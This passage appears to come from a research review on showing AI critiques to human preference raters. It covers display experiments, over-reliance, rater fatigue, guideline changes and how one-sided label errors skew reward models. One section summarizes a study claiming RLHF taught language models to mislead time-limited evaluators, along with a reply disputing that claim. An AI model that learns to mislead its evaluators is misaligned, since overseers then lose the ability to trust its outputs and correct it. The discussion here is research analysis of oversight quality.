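Asking for a label before the critique appears lets the developer measure *h* and *d*, and it may also protect raters from bad advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports this protective effect in a randomized experiment with trainee teachers.

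*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested a similar design. Some participants saw an AI's advice while they judged whether faces matched, and others judged first and saw the advice only if it contradicted them. Among those who judged first, correct advice changed about 59% of the wrong answers it contradicted, and wrong advice changed about 16% of the correct ones. This 43-point gap is much wider than the 24-point gap for Rahman and colleagues' consultants, perhaps because a bare recommendation is less persuasive than an adviser who can argue. But judging first did not significantly change overall accuracy.

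The experiment also suggests that people and AI tend to fail on the same items. Participants' first answers were wrong on about 26% of the items where the advice was wrong, and on 11% of those where it was right. If critics behave the same way, a critic will be less accurate than its average on the items where raters most need it.

Annotators can make their own judgments before seeing a model's output, even at scale. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual project on inferring facts about a speaker from text, annotators labeled over 10,000 instances this way. The model's output included some labels they had missed, such as "vegetarian" for a speaker who complained in Italian that something didn't look vegetarian.

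### The Google DeepMind fact-checking study

The most thorough comparison of displays is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users' prompts in late 2023 and early 2024, so the errors were natural and the researchers did not set how common they were. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the answer key. Raters from Prolific, who could search the web, then judged whether each sentence was accurate.

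The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into factual claims, search the web, select word-for-word quotes, reason about each claim and give a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. The most common verdict became the assistant's answer, and the share of remaining runs that produced it became the confidence score. For example, if 24 of 32 remaining runs gave the verdict "accurate", the assistant's answer was "accurate" with 75% confidence.

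This assistant was right on 87.7% of sentences, while raters working alone in the first wave of the study were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the raters. Using the raters' majority vote on those sentences and the assistant's verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so they probably overstate it slightly.

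#### Nine displays and a control group

In the second wave, Jain and colleagues tested what raters should see on the sentences where the assistant was unsure. They ran ten conditions with an average of 72 raters each, and each rater took part in only one. One group worked alone, and the other nine saw different parts of the assistant's output, with warnings that it could be wrong. The table shows the main results on the 280 sentences. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from raters working alone.

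| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3%, better | 64.0%, no significant change |
| Verdict only | Better | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86%, better | Worse |
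| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84%, better | Worse |
| Two opposed outputs | No significant change | No significant change |

The display of search results and quotes ("evidence") was the only one that significantly raised average accuracy on these sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The paper's appendix gives the unassisted figure as 67.3%, which would make the gain 6 points rather than 4. The displays with reasoning and a verdict helped raters more when the assistant was right but misled them when it was wrong, and their average effect was not significant.

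A good quote can help a rater even if the critic draws the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a lease requires sixty days' notice from the tenant and thirty from the landlord, and the critic confuses the two. A rater who sees only the critic's verdict and reasoning may repeat the error, but one who reads the clause can still get the right answer. Showing quotes works best for factual disputes. There is no web page to quote for a mistake in tone, though a failed test could serve the same purpose for faulty code.

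The evidence for this display is not especially strong. Its p-value was 0.023, and the researchers compared nine displays with the same baseline. If none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would produce a p-value that low about 19% of the time. Each rater also gave only one label per sentence, so the study can't be used to estimate *h* or *d*.

Debate did worse here than in the experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues. Raters who saw two opposed outputs were right 64.9% of the time, significantly less often than raters who saw evidence. The researchers had not trained the assistant to argue both sides. Raters also had twice as much text to read as with the next longest display, and they may have ignored it. A pipeline in which raters spend a few minutes on each item could easily have the same problem.

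#### Whether raters look at the evidence

A critique step should put the relevant passage on the rater's screen and not merely link to it, because evidence helps only if raters read it, and they may not open a link. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 Prolific participants to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two supporting documents one click away. All participants saw the verdict and a confidence score, and two-thirds also saw a written explanation. Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier work that Warren and colleagues cite, participants opened links to outside sources only 22% to 28% of the time.

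Explanations reduced checking. Of the participants who got no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one. Even so, explanations did not significantly increase how often participants accepted a wrong verdict.

A difference in tasks may explain why this result seems inconsistent with the DeepMind study. Warren and colleagues asked participants to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, and the AI was wrong on half the claims. A doubtful participant could choose more research without deciding what was true, whereas a preference rater has to pick an answer.

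#### What raters say and what they earn

Raters' opinions are a poor guide to which display to use. Warren and colleagues' participants rated written explanations as more helpful than a bare restatement of the verdict, but the explanations didn't change how often they relied on the AI. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators with AI assistance reported more confidence and a better understanding of their task but did not work faster. A vendor that surveys its raters after a pilot could therefore find that they like a display that doesn't improve accuracy.

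Paying for accuracy doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Overall accuracy did not significantly improve, and raters who saw the reasoning and verdict still followed the assistant into errors. Unassisted raters with the bonus did better on sentences the assistant got wrong, scoring 67.1% compared with 61.4%. Among raters with the bonus, seeing evidence no longer produced a significant gain over working alone.

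*Bias in the Loop* (2025) also found that performance pay made no meaningful difference to annotators correcting AI-written labels. Annotators with a more favorable view of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected, but over half of the annotators had not taken the attitude survey.

### How practice changed the result

After the second wave, Jain and colleagues wanted more ratings of each sentence, so they opened the evidence display to everyone who had taken part before. A majority vote of these raters was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Using their votes for those sentences and the assistant's verdicts for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set, compared with 89.3% for the same procedure with unassisted raters.

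That comparison was unfair to the unassisted raters because their labels came from the first wave, when they had less practice. The 2-point difference therefore includes any effect of what the raters learned in between. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed.

The third wave provided a fairer comparison because a new unassisted group and three assisted groups worked at the same time. The groups averaged 471 raters each. Unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 sentences where the assistant was unsure, evidence no longer helped significantly. The fullest display, with quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

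With the assistant handling the other sentences, overall accuracy was now 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with raters who saw evidence. The advantage of showing evidence had shrunk from 2 points to 0.2. Someone who had read only about the first two waves would have recommended showing evidence, which practiced raters didn't need.

One explanation is that practice lowered *e* below the break-even point, which is 20% if the help rate is 40% and the harm rate is 10%. At those rates, raters with the first wave's error rate of 24.9% would gain just over 2 percentage points from critiques, while those with the third wave's 17.3% would lose just over 1. The tiny effect of pre-filled labels on Meta's already accurate annotators is consistent with this explanation, though the DeepMind study can't show whether *h* and *d* also changed.

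#### Was it really practice?

Raters were not randomly assigned to gain experience, so the rise from 75.1% to 82.7% may have other causes. Weaker or less interested raters may have dropped out, which would raise the average even if no individual improved. Some raters had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks, so the amount of practice behind the improvement is unknown.

Raters may also have worked more slowly. They completed 25.2 sentences an hour in the first wave and averaged 13 in the third. The third-wave average includes the three assisted groups, and all forms of assistance slowed raters down in the second wave, so it doesn't show how much the unassisted raters slowed. But some of the apparent skill could come from extra time, which a vendor's deadlines might not allow.

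Memory of particular sentences probably explains very little, because a rater with the average workload in every earlier round would have seen about 100 of the 1,918 sentences.

Whether raters improved or weaker ones left, *e* would fall, and with it the benefit of critiques. The cause may therefore not matter much to a developer deciding whether to keep a critique step, but it matters more for predicting how soon the benefit will fall. If individual raters learn, each new recruit needs time to reach the higher level, whereas if weak raters leave, a vendor that screens applicants strictly may have raters at that level from the start.

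These were also crowd raters with a short tutorial, and a vendor's specialists may behave differently. Expertise seems to reduce over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

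### Two later studies with different results

Two 2026 studies tested displays that included the AI's conclusions. Both found overall gains, but they differ on how well people cope when the AI is wrong.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which Jain also led, Prolific participants answered questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. They saw the model's two most likely answers to each question, with a short explanation of each. The gain in accuracy was 17.4 points when the AI was right and not significant when it was wrong. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

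The researchers call this over-reliance, but accuracy did not fall on the questions that the model got wrong. Unassisted participants had answered only 19.3% of those questions correctly, so accuracy had little room to fall. The DeepMind raters were right on 61.5% of the sentences that their assistant got wrong, so a misleading display could lower their accuracy much more. Both groups of participants could also consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so some unassisted participants may have had AI help.

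Participants often stuck with the AI's first suggestion even when the second was right. A pipeline that shows raters two opposed arguments should randomize which comes first, because raters may favor the one they see first.

The other study tested an assistant for reviewing default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and then had each review 12 debt-collection cases from Los Angeles. The students had up to ten minutes per case to decide whether it met seven legal requirements. Some worked alone. The others saw the assistant's verdict on each part of a requirement, a short explanation, and quotes linked to highlighted pages in the case file.

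This is close to the display that harmed practiced raters at DeepMind, yet average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and students took 25.9% less time. They followed the assistant into some errors but caught most of its mistakes, and its correct advice helped more than its wrong advice hurt.

| | DeepMind, second wave | Two suggested answers | Default judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on the items | 60.5% | 37.7% | 87% to 98%, by requirement |
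| Display | Quotes, reasoning and verdict | Two answers with explanations | Verdict, explanation and linked quotes |
| People | Crowd raters after a short tutorial | Crowd workers experienced in evaluating AI | Law students with 80 minutes of training |
| When the AI was wrong | Accuracy fell | No significant gain | Some over-reliance |
| Average effect | Not significant | 28.4% to 38.3% | Up 5.3 points |

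The most obvious explanation is the assistant's accuracy. The court assistant was more accurate than unassisted students on every requirement, so even a student who followed it blindly would have improved. The other two studies deliberately used items on which the AI was unsure.

Suppose a display adds *g* points of accuracy on items where the AI is right and costs *l* points where it is wrong. It raises average accuracy only if the AI is right on more than this share of items:

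$$\frac{l}{g + l}$$

If a display hypothetically added 10 points when the AI was right and subtracted 20 when it was wrong, the AI would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time for the display to help. The display would add 7 points overall if the AI were right on 90% of items and subtract 2 if it were right on 60%. A developer that shows critiques on every comparison may therefore need a different display from one that sends raters only the comparisons that are hard for its critic.

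Checking was also relatively easy in the court study. A case file averaged about 55 pages, and a student could follow a link to the quoted date of last payment in seconds. Accuracy improved most on requirements that involved searching for such facts, and the assistant cut errors about the balance of the debt by 62%. In the study of two suggested answers, suggestions also helped most when they made checking easier, such as by narrowing the search through a long text. On tedious questions, participants sometimes relied on a wrong suggestion instead of doing reasoning they could have done themselves.

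Another difference is that some of the court assistant's benefit came from telling students that nothing was wrong, which a critic that writes only about flaws can't do. When students checked for technical defects that a plaintiff could correct by amending the complaint, the assistant raised the share of valid cases they accepted from 69% to 82%, but raised the share of defective cases they rejected only from 86% to 89%. A critic could be allowed to report that it found no serious problem, but that might lead raters to stop looking.

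The law students were also new to this kind of review and had more time than court staff, who average about four minutes per case. Court staff may need the assistant less because they are experienced, as DeepMind's practiced raters did, or more because they have less time. Worledge and colleagues say that how reliance changes over weeks or months is an open question, and they are planning a year-long study with the court. None of the three studies varied accuracy, ease of checking and training separately, so the explanations for their different results are informed guesses.

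### Rechecking a standing workforce

In a vendor's project, the same people may label comparisons for months. A rater who took part in every DeepMind round before the third wave, with an average workload in each, would have worked less than six hours, not counting work for other teams. A full-time vendor rater would pass that total on the first day. A benefit measured in a one-hour session with newcomers could therefore disappear before the first weekly batch is complete.

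The cheapest precaution is to keep measuring *e* without critiques, separately for new and experienced raters. With about 400 gold labels from each group, a team has roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between DeepMind's first and third waves. This calculation assumes the labels are independent, so the team will need more if a few raters supply most of them.

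Staff turnover makes the overall average misleading. Suppose 30% of labels come from newcomers with the first wave's error rate and 70% from veterans with the third wave's, and critiques still have a 40% help rate and a 10% harm rate. Showing critiques to everyone would lower accuracy by about 0.2 points, while showing them only to newcomers would raise it by about 0.7 points. If the vendor hired many more newcomers, showing critiques to everyone could become worthwhile again.

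Knowing *e* isn't enough if *h* and *d* are also changing. With experience, raters may learn to recognize the critic's typical mistakes, which would make critiques more useful, or they may get used to accepting its claims. A better critic could also restore a benefit that practice had removed. The team should therefore repeat the comparison of displays after a major change to the critic and once raters are used to the work. The comparison should include some gold items on which the critic is wrong.

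## Allowing for fatigue and for changes in the guidelines

Practice is only one reason raters label differently in week ten than in week one. They also tire during a session, their standards can shift over weeks without anyone noticing, and the developer may send the vendor new written instructions. People often call both shifting standards and new instructions "guideline drift", but it helps to distinguish them because only new instructions change which answer is right.

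As with learning during calibration, a before-and-after comparison can't separate any of these changes from the effect of critiques. Each change can also alter *h* and *d*.

### How tiredness could change the effect of a critique

A tired rater, like a rushed one, may ignore critiques or accept them unread. Ignoring them lowers both *h* and *d* toward zero, and accepting them raises both. If a critic objects to 80% of wrong labels and 20% of right ones, a rater who accepts every objection has a help rate of 80% and a harm rate of 20%.

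| Rater | *h* | *d* | Final accuracy, starting from 60% | Final accuracy, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads critiques carefully | 50% | 10% | 74% | 86% |
| Ignores them | 0% | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Accepts every objection | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

The rater who accepts everything ends at 80% from either starting point, because the final labels are the critic's. Accepting everything therefore improves a weak rater's labels but makes a strong rater's worse.

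Tiredness probably raises *e* too. If *e* rose from 10% to 20% over the day, it would pass the careful rater's break-even point of 17%, so the same critiques could do harm in the morning but help by late afternoon, if the rater still reads them.

The share of changed labels may not reveal any of this. Careful raters who start at 60% change 26% of their labels, but the share would also be 26% if 59% of raters accepted every objection and the rest ignored them all. A team therefore has to look at raters individually, and the simplest way to find those who accept everything is to use gold items with deliberately false critiques.

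### Measurements of tiredness

The studies of fatigue and drift described here measure how labels change over time. None of them tested critiques, so the effect on *h* and *d* is an inference.

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. After a training round, the students worked through seven batches between mid-March and late May. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Over the same period, the average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. The increase was clear for two of the three students, and the researchers interpret it as labeling on autopilot.

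That may be right, but attentive annotators also produce runs by chance. If successive labels are independent and each label *i* makes up a share *p* of the total, the average run length is about

$$\frac{1}{1 - \sum_i p_i^2}$$

The final dataset is roughly 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6. The late runs were only a little longer. A student who still read every tweet but now labeled 60% of them neutral, 35% negative and 5% positive would average 1.9. Longer runs can therefore come from a shift in standards or a different mix of tweets, without any loss of attention.

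Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest an alert when the average run of identical answers exceeds 1.8. In a two-way preference task with the answers in random positions, chance alone gives an average of 2, so the alert would go off constantly.

Speed was an even worse warning sign. The students' median time between labels dropped from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but they sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. They also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about.

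Slow work doesn't guarantee quality either. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded what 300 Prolific participants read while they compared pairs of AI answers. Raters agreed more when they reread an answer but less when they spent a long time reading, perhaps because people linger when they are unsure. Participants were more likely to skip the later parts of answers. Each rated only ten pairs, so the study can't show whether tired raters skip more. If they do, critiques that quote from the end of an answer would have more errors to correct late in a shift.

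The strongest predictor of agreement in the Setswana study was how close together in time the three students labeled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three did so within a minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The researchers recommend that annotators finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours. This takes little effort, but the evidence for it is weaker than the gap in kappa suggests. The students' labels were closest in time in the early batches, when they were also fresh from training, and later batches ran into coursework deadlines. Near-perfect agreement on such a subjective task may also mean that they sometimes sat side by side, although the procedure called for independent work. Nobody knows how much accuracy fell, because there was no answer key.

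*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) comes closer to production work, with 15 professional annotators comparing AI answers. Five picked the better answer, five used a five-point scale, and five set sliders for how much they supported and opposed each answer. Du reports that quality declined by 0.08 an hour with the simple choice, 0.06 with the scale and 0.03 with the sliders.

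It is unclear what those numbers mean in practice. If 0.08 meant a loss of eight percentage points of accuracy an hour, a rater who began the day at 80% would be no better than chance after four hours, which is hard to believe of professionals. With five people per format, one or two who tire quickly could also account for the whole difference. The result is a reason to test labeling formats for fatigue, but the rates are too uncertain to use in a forecast.

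Du's measurements of self-agreement are more useful here. When annotators relabeled some of the items a week later, their self-agreement was 0.73 with the simple choice, 0.76 with the scale and 0.84 with the sliders. If the first figure is raw percentage agreement, annotators changed 27% of their choices without reading any critique, about the same as the 26% that careful raters in the example above changed after reading one. People presumably change fewer labels after a minute than after a week, but this much inconsistency is another reason to include a second-look control.

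### Slow shifts in a rater's standards

A night's sleep should relieve fatigue, but it won't reverse a change in what a rater considers a serious flaw. One way to look for such a change is to show raters some of their earlier items again without telling them.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used these hidden repeats in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of an overused phrase in research papers. Two of the researchers judged whether each of 1,000 uses annoyed them, without knowing which papers the uses came from. In each of two batches, 40 items from early in an annotator's sequence came up again later under new identifiers. One annotator gave repeated items the same label 76% of the time, and the other 84%. The two agreed with each other on about 74% of items, so the first annotator agreed with their own earlier labels hardly more often than with their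 colleague's.

These percentages include both drift and random inconsistency, and only the direction of the changes can separate the two. Suppose a rater changes 19 of 80 repeated labels. If ten changes are toward the stricter label and nine toward the more lenient one, they look like random inconsistency. If sixteen are toward the stricter label and three toward the more lenient one, they look like drift, because a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

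The phrase study also showed signs of drift. The annotator with the lower self-agreement reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. All four of this annotator's "annoying" labels for papers from 2019 came in the second batch, and the share of recent uses the annotator found annoying rose from 11.5% in the main set to 17.9% in a later one. Because the items came in random order, the shift should have affected old and recent papers about equally, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the absolute rates.

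Raters' standards can also shift because the material changes. Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some older papers in their second batch because earlier research had found that people apply a category more or less readily depending on how common it is. Production pipelines are prone to this kind of shift. As the model improves and serious errors become rare, raters may start to treat minor ones as serious and accept more trivial critiques, which would raise *d*. Raters whose standards have loosened would dismiss some valid critiques, which would lower *h*.

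Hiring more raters doesn't remove a shift in preferences that many of them share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* illustrates this with invented figures. If 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer, the overall preference for it rises by 3 points, however many raters there are. The paper has no rater data, and most of the evidence it cites on strain comes from content moderation. But it makes the useful point that preference datasets usually lack records of workload, breaks and time on task, so a team that wants to investigate fatigue later has to start logging these now.

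Removing inconsistent raters can itself change the labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, because the inconsistency leaned in particular directions. If a team drops raters partway through a critique pilot for failing hidden repeats, the removals may change its labels more than the critiques do. The team should set the exclusion rule before the pilot starts and report the result with and without the exclusions.

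### Time limits

A short time limit forces raters to guess about the critiques they can't check. Take the critic that objects to 80% of wrong labels and 20% of right ones. Suppose raters who check its objections accept 90% of the valid ones and 10% of the invalid ones, while raters with no time to check accept half of each.

| Share of objections the rater has time to check | *h* | *d* | Break-even *e* |
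|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72% | 2% | 3% |
| A quarter | 48% | 8% | 14% |
| None | 40% | 10% | 20% |

In this example, the break-even error rate rises from 3% to 14% when time is cut so that raters can check only a quarter of objections. A critique step that improves good raters' labels when they have plenty of time could easily make those labels worse when time is short.

The best-known experiment with time-limited evaluators doesn't show how large the real effect is. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 evaluators through Upwork and gave them three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which most people would need a quarter of an hour to read. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Everyone on a task had the same limit, so the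 experiment can't show what more time would have achieved.

Even before the models went through RLHF, evaluators misjudged 41% to 43% of the answers about passages and 31% of the programs. After RLHF, they misjudged 48% or 58% of the answers, depending on the reward model, and 46% of the programs. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so less effort doesn't explain the increase. A critique experiment run under these conditions would start with a very high *e*, as does one with many planted flaws.

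In a later reply, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the explanation for why the models became more misleading. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and that it never gave the reward model the passage. They re-ran only one setting with these problems fixed and a newer model. Accuracy rose to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate.

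The critics did not repeat the human part of the study. Their criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers, but the evaluators did make those errors on the answers they saw. The modest lesson for someone planning a critique step is that people with three minutes and a long document are often wrong. Nobody has yet measured how their response to critiques changes with the time limit.

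### When new instructions change the right answer

The clearest reported change to raters' own instructions came at GlobalLogic, which stopped letting Gemini raters skip prompts outside their expertise. Suppose raters had been skipping 20% of prompts and were wrong on 15% of the rest, but would have been wrong on 40% of those they skipped. Once they have to rate everything, *e* rises from 15% to 20%, even though the raters are no worse at the job. Raters are also least able to check critiques on the added prompts, so *h* would probably fall and *d* rise.

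Other revisions change what counts as a better answer. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 the company reorganized it around five values, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI also retired most of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that style should follow each user's preferences, as shown by the user's feedback and context.

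A change in the guidelines can raise a critic's harm rate even if the critic and the raters stay the same. Suppose raters' instructions followed the Model Spec, although it isn't a rating manual and a developer may revise the instructions on a different date. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the earlier version had a section called "be curious". Now suppose a rater compares two answers that both give sixty days as the notice period in a lease. The first is brief, which is what this user's past feedback favors, and the second adds some friendly questions about the tenancy. A critic trained on the earlier version might fault the brief answer for showing no interest in the user. Under the new version the brief answer is probably better, so a rater who follows the critic would abandon a correct label.

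Such a revision may affect only a small share of comparisons, since thezvi considers the two versions similar in practice, but the share is hard to estimate and may change over time. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. Raters who applied a new standard immediately would therefore see many answers written to the old one, and the mix of flaws would shift again as the models were brought into line with the new text.

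Revisions are also frequent enough to occur during a contract. The previous version of the Model Spec dates from August 18, about ten weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) announced other changes in the summer of 2025, after a survey of more than 1,000 people.

### Critiques and new guidelines in the same week

Suppose a team introduces critiques and new guidelines on the same Monday, and accuracy on gold items rises from 70% to 78%. The team is inclined to credit the critiques with 8 points. But it also has some raters who received the new guidelines and no critiques, and they reach 75%. The guidelines account for 5 points and the critiques for 3:

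$$78 - 70 = (75 - 70) + (78 - 75)$$

This works only if the team assigned raters to the two groups at random.

The mistake would inflate the estimated help rate. Suppose the harm rate is 8%. With *e* at 25%, a gain of 3 points implies a help rate of 36%. A team that attributed all 8 points to critiques and used the old *e* of 30% would calculate a help rate of 45%. It would then expect too much from critiques in its next project.

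The 3 points are the benefit of critiques under the new guidelines, and the benefit may have been larger under the old ones. If the new guidelines tell raters to check every figure against the source document, raters will catch the thirty-day error in the lease answer even without a critique, so a critique that points it out adds no further benefit.

A team without a comparison group can still roughly estimate the effect of critiques if it collected first labels. In this example, first labels under the new guidelines should be about 75% accurate and final labels about 78%. The 3-point difference includes whatever raters would have gained from a second look alone. Raters who know a critique is coming may also put less care into their first label, which would make the critiques look better than they are.

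All of these figures depend on an up-to-date answer key. Suppose the new guidelines reverse the right answer on 10% of gold items and the team forgets to relabel them. Raters who are truly right 75% of the time, on reversed and unchanged items alike, would then score

$$0.90 \times 75\% + 0.10 \times 25\% = 70\%$$

The new guidelines would seem to have had no effect. The group with critiques would score 72.4% instead of 78%, and the apparent benefit of critiques would shrink from 3 points to 2.4. On the reversed items, the team would also count every helpful revision as harmful and vice versa.

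### Checks to build into the pipeline

The timing of a change gives the best clue to its cause.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Labels get worse during a session and recover after rest | Gold items spread over early and late hours, with all items in random order |
| Shifting standards | The change builds over weeks and differs between raters | Hidden repeats from earlier weeks |
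| New instructions | Many raters change soon after the same date | Dated guideline versions and relabeled gold items |

Random order matters because vendors may have reasons to queue items by topic, length or difficulty. If the longest contracts always come last, raters will look tired at the end of the day even when they aren't. The order should also mix items with and without critiques, so that fatigue affects both.

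In a critique project, hidden repeats should come from items that the rater first labeled without a critique, because a rater who has read a critique of an item may remember it. Both labels should also be made under the same version of the guidelines, because a rater who changes a label to follow new instructions is doing the job properly. Repeats measure only consistency, and a rater can be consistently wrong, so the project still needs gold items.

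The team should record with each label the version of the guidelines the rater was using, and the versions of the critic and of the model that wrote the answers. OpenAI gives each version of its Model Spec a dated web address, and the same practice would suit rating instructions. Raters read new instructions at different times, so the date on the document isn't enough to tell which version a rater was using. A vendor can log when each rater first opens the new version, and the team can leave the changeover days out of its comparison.

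After each revision, experts should relabel the gold items before anyone uses them to score raters. If there are too many to relabel at once, the experts can start with the items the revision seems likely to affect and add a random sample of the others, since people who write guidelines don't always foresee which labels a revision will change. Keeping the old labels lets the team score earlier work by the standard that applied at the time.

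The team should also report results for each batch, because an average over a six-week contract could hide a decline in the benefit from critiques. In the Setswana project, kappa was 0.76 overall, which is excellent on the scale the researchers used, but it had fallen to 0.60 by the final batch.

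## Following revised labels into the reward model

A critique step can make labels more accurate and still lead to a worse reward model. The reward model learns any consistent pattern in its training labels, so the kinds of errors that critiques remove and add matter as well as the number.

### Random errors and one-sided errors

Suppose 70% of raters truly prefer answer A on some kind of comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a score gap of 0.85 in A's favor. If 21% of all labels flip at random, A's share of the labels falls to 0.70 × 0.79 + 0.30 × 0.21, or 61.6%. The gap shrinks to 0.47, but A still ranks first.

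Suppose a critic repeats one mistaken complaint about answers like A, and the same number of labels all move from A to B. A's share falls to 49%, the gap becomes −0.04, and the reward model ranks B first.

If *p* is the share who truly prefer A and *s* is the share of labels that change, A's recorded share is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(1 - 2s) \;\text{ with random flips,} \qquad p - s \;\text{ with one-sided errors.}$$

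Random flips can reverse the order only if more than half of the labels flip, but one-sided errors reverse it as soon as *s* exceeds *p* − ½. A small *s* is therefore enough when the comparison is close.

| Raters who truly prefer A | True gap | 21% of labels flip at random | 21% of labels all move to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.66 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

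Collecting more labels helps only when the errors are random. In the 70% case, a team would need about three times as many labels to be as confident as before that A is ahead. If the errors are one-sided, more labels only make the team more confident that B is ahead.

A reward model is seldom trained on the same pair many times, so a mistaken complaint does little damage unless it recurs on pairs that share some feature. In the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons, critiques correct 200 labels and spoil 60, raising accuracy from 60% to 74%. Suppose 100 of those comparisons are between a direct answer and a hedged one, the direct answer is always better, and raters initially label 60 of them correctly. If the critic calls every direct answer overconfident, and all 60 spoiled labels come from this group, accuracy within the group drops from 60% to zero, while overall accuracy still rises by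 14 points. The reward model is then trained on 100 pairs in which the hedged answer always wins, and the assistant may learn to hedge on prompts that no rater saw.

Small shifts can also grow during the assistant's training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes a case where one-sided errors raise the preference for a type of answer from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the score gap. Training usually penalizes the assistant for drifting from its starting point. If λ is the strength of that penalty, the ideal end point of training multiplies the odds of the favored answer by exp(0.12/λ), which more than triples them when λ is 0.1. Real training stops short of that ideal, so the figure is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

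The same paper illustrates what happens when raters' errors are correlated. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. If all 1,000 read the same critic's comments, they could become a single group, equivalent to about ten independent raters at the same correlation. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters.

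But consistent error sometimes does less harm than random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a consistent shift in how raters used the grading scale barely affected a reward model, while random labels cut its average benchmark score from 84% to 80% when they replaced a quarter of the data and to 76% when they replaced half. The shift presumably had little effect because it didn't favor one kind of answer. A critic could therefore do damage if it is harsh only about brevity, but may do none if it makes every rater a little harsher on both answers.

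### Wu's three experiments

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) looked for unreliable preferences in human and AI raters, then trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels. This work is probably the closest anyone has come to following the problem through the whole pipeline, although its human and reward-model experiments are less connected than they look.

#### Raters who don't notice a swap

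Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After some of their choices, they saw a new page with one answer under a heading that identified it as their selection, and were asked to explain their choice. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

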